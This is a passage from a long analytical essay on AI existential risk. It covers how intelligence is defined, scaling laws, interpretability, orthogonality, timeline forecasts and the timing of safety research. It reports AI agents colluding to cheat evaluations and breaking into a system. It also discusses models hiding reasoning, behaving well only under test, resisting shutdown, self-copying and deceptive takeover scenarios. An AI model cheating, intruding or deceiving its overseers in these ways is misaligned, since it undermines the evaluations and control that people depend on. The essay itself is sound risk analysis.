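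The investigation's agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as saying that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". They could not rule out that the model doing the analysis had misled them.

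### What would settle the question

Researchers can test many of the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe of this size, though only an actual catastrophe could prove beyond doubt that it can. Any number of years without one would not prove that AI can't cause one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends measuring both the abilities that could undermine human control and how often, and why, systems use them. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can copy itself to other machines, resist shutdown and improve the software that supports it. If a system could keep running on outside computers while skilled people tried to remove it, the claim that operators can always switch AI off would be much harder to defend. It would be reassuring if successive generations of AI failed at these tasks under realistic conditions, even when given every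 opportunity to succeed. However, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it.

The questions the Hugging Face investigation left out are among the most useful to answer next. Researchers could put the same models in simulated versions of the incident where cheating required causing progressively worse harm. If the agents stopped once people were likely to get hurt, the break-in would look more like reckless cheating than an early form of takeover. If they carried on, that would lend much stronger support to the premise that a capable system with the wrong aims would resist correction. The investigators could not run such tests on the main model involved because they had no way to query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

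There is almost an agreed test for pandemic risk. The forecasters who studied the Active Site trial said that if a repeat found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the practical barriers still hold. For scenarios in which machines replace people altogether, the evidence to watch is whether robots can run and repair mines, power stations and chip factories without human help.

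Tests on models cannot cover everything, since the *Singapore Consensus* points out that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers also ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risks are locked in, and whether anyone can produce it sooner. The virology forecasts are a warning about this timing, because most participants expected no model to pass a particular test until after 2030, yet one had passed it before the institute published their answers.

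## What is not understood about intelligence, and what follows

Tests show what an AI system did under particular conditions. Researchers have no theory of how abilities and aims arise in such systems, so they cannot say from these tests what a later, more capable system would do. They disagree about what intelligence is, cannot predict which abilities the next model will gain, and can interpret only a small part of what happens inside a model. They also dispute whether a very capable system would have aims of its own. Some people conclude from this that advanced AI is too dangerous to build, while others conclude that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

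### Two definitions of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, drew on more than 70 existing definitions and reduced them to one. Intelligence, they wrote, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, also gave a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), where *w*(*μ*) = 2^(−*K*(*μ*)).

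Here *π* is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, *w* is the environment's weight, and *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has about 1,000 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

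Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a computer can only approximate the score, which makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects that justification. The choice of weights matters because an agent that excels in simple environments but fails in complicated ones can outscore a steadier agent under one set of weights and score below it under another.

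The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can make an unintelligent system skilful. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same credit for chess, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, provided both began with the same knowledge.

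Chollet's definition leaves out how much a system can already do. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) has the same problem with its own measure, which divides what a system learns by the energy it uses in learning. A system that has stopped learning scores zero, even though stopping does not make it stupid, so the paper counts its stored knowledge separately. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that memory and brute force do not solve. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

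Judging the danger requires knowing both what a system can already do and how quickly it learns. A system that learns slowly could still know how to break into a power grid if it had enough data, and one that learns quickly would be harder to stop once defenders changed their methods. But neither definition covers what a system would use its abilities for. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, scores a system on rewards that are set by its environment.

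### Whether the definition matters

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in public in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a single scale running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Kevin Kelly had made a similar objection to Russell. Pinker added that any real system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

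In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point models will be more intelligent than people. He says the argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. In support, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that psychologists have found the same pattern in rats and primates. In AI models too, the generations that translate best also write better sonnets and make better political forecasts.

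The evidence for a common ability behind different skills is weaker in AI than in animals. Each generation of models had more data and computing power than the last, so many skills would have improved together even without a common ability. The skills that companies already measure are improving either way, but they are a less reliable guide to untested ones. Pinker's point about experiment still holds if intelligence can be ranked. Even a model cleverer than any biologist might be unable to determine whether a new pathogen would spread until a person or machine did the laboratory work.

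### What scaling laws predict

AI companies can predict one thing about a larger model quite well. During the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and its average error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. The relationship, called a scaling law, has roughly the form

error = *a* + *b*/*C*^*α*,

where *C* is the computing power and developers estimate the constants *a*, *b* and *α* from smaller models. If *α* were 0.05, ten times as much computing power would cut the part of the error above the floor *a* by about 11%.

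But this is an average over all kinds of text. The same fall in error could come from knowing more surnames or from following a longer argument, and the formula does not show which. Many useful or dangerous tasks also require a series of correct steps, so steady progress on the steps can look like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

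This is one way in which "emergent" abilities could be a mirage, as one of the works RAND cited suggests. The explanation is little help to a forecaster, who would need to know in advance how many steps a task has and how the average error translates into success at each one. Nobody knows either for a task such as deceiving a safety inspector. A law about predicting text also does not cover the further training that companies now give models after the first stage, or the extra time they let models reason before answering.

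### Hard proofs and easy questions

The abilities that have emerged so far are very uneven. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Yet leading models still sometimes fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam*, by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on this and 543 other questions, using tasks that most people find simple.

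The questions come in groups of four close variants. The team put each question to each model six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and meeting the stricter standard for 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter standard.

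If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, since 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Those questions are hard to identify in advance. When one of the top 12 models had trouble with a group, usually only one of the group's four variants caused it. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants, which had the same logic, caused very few errors. A tester who tried only those three variants would have had little reason to expect a problem.

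Longer reasoning helped some models far more than others. When the team increased reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the strict standard rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, but Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test, so their results exaggerate how often models fail easy questions in general. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the questions they tried from the final set correctly, a smaller share than the best models got right on a single try. People and models differ most in which questions they find hard. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while models showed the opposite pattern, so human intuition about what is hard is a poor guide to what a model can do.

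This unevenness may offer less protection than it seems to. A plan with 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only about 37% of the time if any mistake ruined it, but a system that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better. Safeguards can be unreliable too. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 will still comply about 1,000 times if people ask it a million times.

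### Looking inside a model

If developers could read a model's aims and reasoning directly, they would depend less on tests. They were far from this in April 2025, as Dario Amodei described in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a model summarises a document, he wrote, its makers do not know at any precise level why it picks one word over another. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a trained model consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

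Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept. Some neurons did, but most responded to a mixture of unrelated concepts, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. Researchers then found a mathematical technique for separating the mixture into "features", which are combinations of neurons that match a recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% at most.

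Researchers could also trace a few of a model's chains of reasoning. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated the one for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools.

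Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power in an AI model. He expected it within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, so the systems that most need the scan could be built before it is ready.

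Events in 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet reliably read a model's internals. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence and the reports of models hiding their reasoning are indirect evidence, since both would be surprising if developers could already do this. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators had to infer the agents' motives largely from what the agents had written and done.

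Outward behaviour is least informative about the case people fear most, an AI that deceives its makers. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence behaves well until its makers believe they have solved alignment and later kills almost everyone. Pinker thinks most such stories are preposterous, but a patient deceiver would look exactly like an honest system until it acted, so good behaviour could not show which one people had built.

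Amodei points out that the same opacity makes the danger hard to prove. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, and that he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. The break-in has since provided some evidence, although the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer, not people.

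### Whether intelligence brings aims of its own

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on something like this thesis, because a superintelligence would be no threat if greater intelligence always brought better morals. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a real system is to have bad aims.

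Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They think each claim is true in its own sense of the word, but the conclusion follows only if both claims use the same sense.

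If "intelligence" in the argument for AI risk means general intelligence, then orthogonality, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a greater intellect should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, a program that plays Go better than any human has plenty of it, but the program has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a program that can do this, and that even considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why such a program could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

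It might well have that thought and carry on anyway. A system has to judge its goals by some standard, and if that standard is its present goals, it will usually keep them. Müller and Cannon consider two replies, that no goal is better than any other and that a system might know what is right but have no motive to do it. They answer that people who warn about AI should then state and defend these assumptions. That is a fair demand to make of a proof, but a risk assessment requires less, because one capable system with bad aims could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most others revised theirs.

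Even a system that can reflect might not be safe. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligence might come to agree. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do enormous damage. They end by saying that they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

A simpler objection is that computers do not want anything. Gowers relied on it in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky that was never published. He argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. By October 2026 he had come to regard the arguments he used to make as "layer-1", meaning that people think of them first and that they already have well-known answers. He concluded that a sceptic needs a reply to those answers, but not that the answers are right.

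Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people can reason about an advanced AI as though it had wants, whether or not it has any. A chess program has no desire to win, but a player who assumes that it "wants" to win will predict its moves well. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about their book, accepts that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether to treat AI as an agent with preferences. The chess example does not settle this, because it shows that the assumption works within a game, while the takeover argument needs a system to keep the same aim across situations.

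How dangerous an aim is also depends on its form. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a strict kind of goal-directedness called utility maximisation, in which a system always does whatever it expects to produce the most of some quantity. Such a system has reason to control anything that might help, which brings it into conflict even with those whose goals seem compatible. For example, a world of red cubes could satisfy both an agent that wants everything to be red and one that wants everything to be a cube, but the two might still fight over materials and energy. A system that only tries to finish its current task and then stops has much less reason to take over. Nobody yet knows which description will better fit the most capable systems.

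### Two opposite inferences

Ignorance alone does not support either of two responses to these gaps: that people cannot call something safe if they do not understand it, or that they cannot call it dangerous, or even possible, if they cannot define it. Asteroids help to show why.

Astronomers know which quantities they are uncertain about when they assess an asteroid. The energy of an impact is half the mass times the square of the speed. If two estimates of an asteroid's diameter differ by a factor of two, the estimates of its energy differ by a factor of eight at the same density and speed, and a better measurement of its size will resolve the difference. Better data on 2024 YR4 reduced the odds of an impact almost to zero. Astronomers can also estimate the danger from asteroids that nobody has found. AI researchers lack the equations as well as the data, so they can collect many more test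 results without getting much closer to knowing how dangerous AI is.

The first inference is reasonable if it means only that nobody should certify such a system as safe, but a system that nobody has shown to be safe may still be safe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, saying that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That conclusion also depends on the claims that such a system would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. Ignorance can't support the second claim, because people who don't know what goals training produces can't know that most of them are bad. The claim needs positive evidence, such as the way training rewards a model for cheating successfully.

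The argument that AI is dangerous because intelligence is poorly understood must explain why experience cannot take the place of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to think it fairly safe because so many patients had taken it. Relying on experience works when early failures are survivable and later cases resemble earlier ones. Yudkowsky denies that superintelligence would meet those conditions, while LeCun expects AI to meet them as aircraft did. Ignorance about intelligence therefore does not settle the question by itself, because the answer depends on how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones.

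The second inference fails for a simpler reason if it assumes that something must be defined before it can exist or do harm. Plague killed people long before anyone knew about bacteria. In 2011 Legg and Veness warned that, without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers trying to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure their progress. Fifteen years later, machines are proving famous theorems even though there is still no agreed definition.

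A sceptic could argue instead that superintelligence is self-contradictory, like the idea of a largest number. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept incoherent, and a machine with the "perfect omniscience" that Pinker attributes to the doomsday scenarios would be impossible. But a system would not need omniscience to overpower people, just as people gained control of the gorillas' forests without knowing everything.

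The lack of a definition makes policy harder. A treaty banning superintelligence would need a test that inspectors could apply, and no one can disprove a prediction of superintelligence that doesn't specify what would count. Both problems are good reasons to write rules about specific abilities, such as self-copying, but neither is evidence about how large the danger is.

Ignorance about intelligence makes a wider range of estimates reasonable, both high and low. If that range includes extinction, Price's principle is a reason to investigate, but it does not help determine which estimate is right.

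### Discoveries that would narrow the disagreement

A theory that predicted a new model's abilities would probably help most. Developers could test one without agreeing on what intelligence is. Before training each model, they would publish a list of the dangerous tasks they expect it to manage and how reliably. If their predictions were right for several generations, the risk from AI would become a little more like the risk from asteroids, and people could argue about measurements. If unpredicted dangerous abilities kept appearing, the case for stopping to test before each large increase in computing power would be stronger.

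An imperfect scan for hidden aims could still be useful. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and their scan detects 90% of such aims but raises a false alarm for 5% of models without one. A clean result would lower the chance to about 1.2%, and an alarm would raise it to about 67%. Researchers could measure the scan's real error rates by repeating the experiment that Amodei describes, hiding faults in increasingly capable models and checking whether auditors still find them. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so success in these tests would be less conclusive than failure.

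Researchers could also test part of Müller and Cannon's objection by training models of increasing ability to pursue a strange but harmless aim, such as using one colour in every design, and then giving them opportunities to reflect on it. If the more capable models abandoned the aim more often, even though training hadn't rewarded this, orthogonality would look less relevant to real systems. If they kept it and became better at protecting it from correction, the case for ranking AI among the gravest risks would be stronger. The results would be hard to interpret without a working scan, because models learn from human writing, in which people often change their minds, and a model could imitate that without changing its aim.

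## Whether uncertainty about timing justifies safety research now

Many of the tests and tools that would narrow the disagreement about AI would take years to develop, and nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Some people see this uncertainty as a reason to fund safety research now, because anyone who waits until the date is clear may start too late.

### What a delay costs

Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that advanced AI arrives within *t* years. Research that takes *L* years and starts today will be ready unless AI arrives first, so its chance of being ready is 1 − *F*(*L*). If people put off the start by *d* years, the chance falls to 1 − *F*(*L* + *d*). The delay therefore costs

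*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within 15, and that the safety research takes five years. Starting now gives an 80% chance of finishing before AI arrives. Waiting ten years to start lowers that chance by 30 percentage points, to 50%. The delay matters only if AI arrives between five and 15 years from now, because otherwise the research would be too late or in time on either schedule.

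Now suppose AI is closer, with a 60% chance of arriving within five years and a 90% chance within 15. Delaying the research by ten years still lowers the chance of being ready by 30 percentage points, but even starting immediately gives only a 40% chance. Research alone would come too late in most cases, which favours faster research or slower AI development. If the chance of arrival within two years is 35%, finishing the research in two years instead of five would raise the chance of being ready to 65%. Pausing AI development for three years while the research continued would have the same effect.

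Being ready is worth only as much as the harm it prevents. Let *h* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives without the research, and *r* the share of that risk the research would remove. Avoiding the delay then lowers the risk of catastrophe by

[*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)] × *h* × *r*.

With a 30-point loss, an *h* of 2% and an *r* of one quarter, that comes to 0.15 percentage points, or 12 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

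The least certain number may be *L*. Amodei's guess that a reliable scan for hidden aims was five to ten years away is one of the few public estimates, and nobody knows whether such a scan would be enough. Research projects also vary in length, and a one-year project may well finish in time even when a five-year one probably won't. A short deadline therefore affects which research to start more than whether to start any.

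Delaying research makes it finish sooner only if the delay saves more time than it takes. Later researchers have better tools and can work faster, but a five-year project cannot finish sooner by starting ten years later. Delay can also make the work cheaper or better directed, and the good arguments for waiting are mostly about these benefits.

### What forecasters expect now

In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

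From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI itself was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their model, run less than three months earlier, had put the odds of so large an effect by November below 4%. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for replacing research staff was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the calculations use the same estimate about one company. A model that has just missed by so much also deserves less trust about next year.

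Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips until about ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil told Patel that the evidence does not justify high confidence in this.

Toby Ord thinks people should stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he recommends a wide spread of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and many give wide ranges themselves. His own 80% range runs from three years to 100. In July, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

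| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | About 20% within five years, median 2038 |

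The forecasts concern different events, but each can supply a value for *F*. Ord's values are close to those in the first invented example. His median is about 12 years away, so by his figures a seven-year delay to a five-year project would lower the chance of finishing in time by about 30 percentage points.

By the AI Futures Project's figures, research finished at the end of 2027 would still have a 35–65% chance of being too late. That is a better argument for slowing AI down than for a new five-year programme, and Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a slower pace. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Patel, Christiano fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through its development, and that American companies could then no longer slow down even if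 they saw their models going wrong. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, although he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a sensible plan.

### How past forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, evaluated 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

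Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

Other evidence is more favourable to the forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the score was 40.7%. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

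Over a longer period, researchers have also predicted advances in AI too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, records that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build his ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The site collects only failures, so it cannot show how often such predictions fail, but it shows that eminent researchers can be decades too early.

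Even one group's forecasts can change substantially within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and in July they revised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines had hardly changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), but three months later they changed a great deal. Nobody can stop and restart a five-year research programme each time the forecasts change.

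Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to choose a convenient date because experts consider it credible. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. He thinks this is unlikely to happen before the events arrive, and by then only crude responses will be left.

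### Waiting for clear signs

The economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). His reasons were that people will know more about AI later and can have more money to spend on it if they save now. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 building up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He said a field is worth building only just before people need it, and that useful work on a problem usually starts from concrete designs. Hanson did not want everyone to ignore AI, but on his view a few people keeping watch would be enough until signs of a problem appeared.

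That plan works if the warning comes more than *L* years before advanced AI does. Hanson expected a long warning because most innovation consists of many small improvements. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but the average matters less here than the spread of possible arrival times. Suppose the average is 200 years. If progress is so steady that the true figure must be within 10% of that, a ten-year delay now adds no risk. If a single breakthrough could bring AI in any year, with a 1 in 200 chance each year, the chance that AI arrives is about 2.5% within five years and 7.2% within 15, so the same delay adds nearly five percentage points of risk.

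Hanson had earlier argued, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), that the main good reason for society to worry so early was "foom", in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. Without foom, he expected law, competition and politics to restrain AI systems as they restrain firms and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* agrees that whether such a rapid takeoff is possible is a "huge crux".

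One weakness of the comparison with firms is that firms consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents and testify in court. Outsiders rely on this for much of their control over firms. If AI systems did most of the work, those checks could weaken over several years without a sudden takeoff. Hanson might reply that several years is enough time to respond, which is true if people notice the change and are willing to reverse it.

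The case for waiting has weakened considerably since 2019. Researchers now have real systems to study, and the Hugging Face break-in is the kind of concrete problem Hanson wanted to see first. By his own rule about building fields, people should act now. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. If a new field takes about a decade to build, people should start about a decade before they might need it, and even Erdil's median estimate is only 14 years away.

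A policy of waiting for signs can go on indefinitely unless its supporters say beforehand which signs would be enough. Someone could still say that the real signs have not appeared. In 2019 Hanson considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, an impressive advance but no larger than earlier ones.

Hanson also worried that years of public alarm would lead people to ignore the danger by the time it became acute. Ord has a similar fear about 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. These concerns are a good reason to be careful about naming dates, but they apply much less to research that makes no public predictions.

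### Saving the money for later

A donor who doesn't fund research today can invest the money and buy more research later. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens (2021) models this choice mathematically. Donors start with a fixed sum and decide every ten years how much to spend on safety research, while the rest earns a return. They don't know when advanced AI will arrive or how much research will be enough. If they have bought enough by the time it arrives, their benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the money left over. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

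The best plan depends on the median date for advanced AI.

| Median arrival | Best spending plan |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% of the money a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | A peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The best rate of spending is higher if AI arrives sooner, but it does not exceed 5% a year in any case. If early arrival is unlikely enough, uncertainty about the date favours saving first.

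The same model can be applied to researchers' time, with recruitment taking the place of investment. In one example, the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruitment enlarges it by 20% a year, and the median arrival date for AI is 2050. The best plan is then to do nothing but recruit until 2050, even though AI has an even chance of arriving before anyone does any research. The field would take about 25 years to reach the size it needs, so research done much earlier would probably have fallen short anyway.

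Dickens calls this a toy model. It assumes donors can turn money into finished research instantly, which amounts to setting *L* to zero. The argument for starting early depends on *L* being several years, so the model leaves out the main reason for urgency. The low spending rates also depend on how much donors value leftover money. In an earlier version where leftover money had no value, donors spent far more each decade, and in some cases they spent everything at once.

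The model doesn't describe governments very well either. A philanthropist can save money to spend on AI safety later, but a finance ministry that doesn't fund the research will normally spend the money on something else.

A newer reason to save money for later research is that AI systems may soon do much of the work. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that an employer could hire as many copies of a capable AI researcher as it could afford, without recruiting or training them. If such systems worked ten times as fast as people, five years of research would take six months. But this helps only if AI that can do the research arrives at least six months before AI that can escape control. People would also have to trust the results, and checking them may require the kind of tools that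 today's researchers are trying to build.

### Which work to do early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), written long before the current forecasts, divided work on existential risk by when it is most valuable. Ord wrote that people see the distant future less clearly, so research on a distant threat may address the wrong danger or a problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

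Some other work is more valuable when done early. Discovering that researchers are working on the wrong problem is more useful before they have spent years on it. Training and recruitment have longer to produce benefits if they happen sooner, and recruits can bring in others. Ord thought an hour of such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on.

Ord added a further reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Some research may also have to be done in sequence, in which case extra money spent late cannot make up for lost time. This reason bears most directly on *L*, but it was the one Ord was least sure of. The examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

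When Ord wrote this, surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the most prominent researchers gave even odds by 2050. He concluded that the next decade should be spent mainly on choosing a direction and building up the field, with most research on specific risks to follow. That decade has now passed, so by his own reasoning the balance should have moved towards direct research, especially since anyone can now experiment on capable models.

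But Ord doesn't think everyone should switch to quick projects. He suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more, while governments and other institutions do too little to prepare for early arrival. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project much better than the alternatives can easily remain the best choice after a loss of that size.

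Forethought compares how much good the same effort could do if AI researchers' work became fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time would let the field grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought, and at that rate would be two to seven times as large by 2035. But a donor's contribution could do more if automation came early, because fewer others would be working on the problem and the higher risk of a takeover would leave more danger to remove.

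In a note it describes as rough, Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably do the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. It recommends that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on the early part of that range, and that donors focus on the later part, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. The note leaves out how likely each date is, but its advice on whether to spend or save is still sensible, because people who can do useful research today cannot save their working hours for later.

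### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can make AI more useful, and so bring advanced AI closer. Christiano developed the method of training models on human feedback while leading OpenAI's alignment work. Companies then used it to turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use, which attracted investment to the whole industry.

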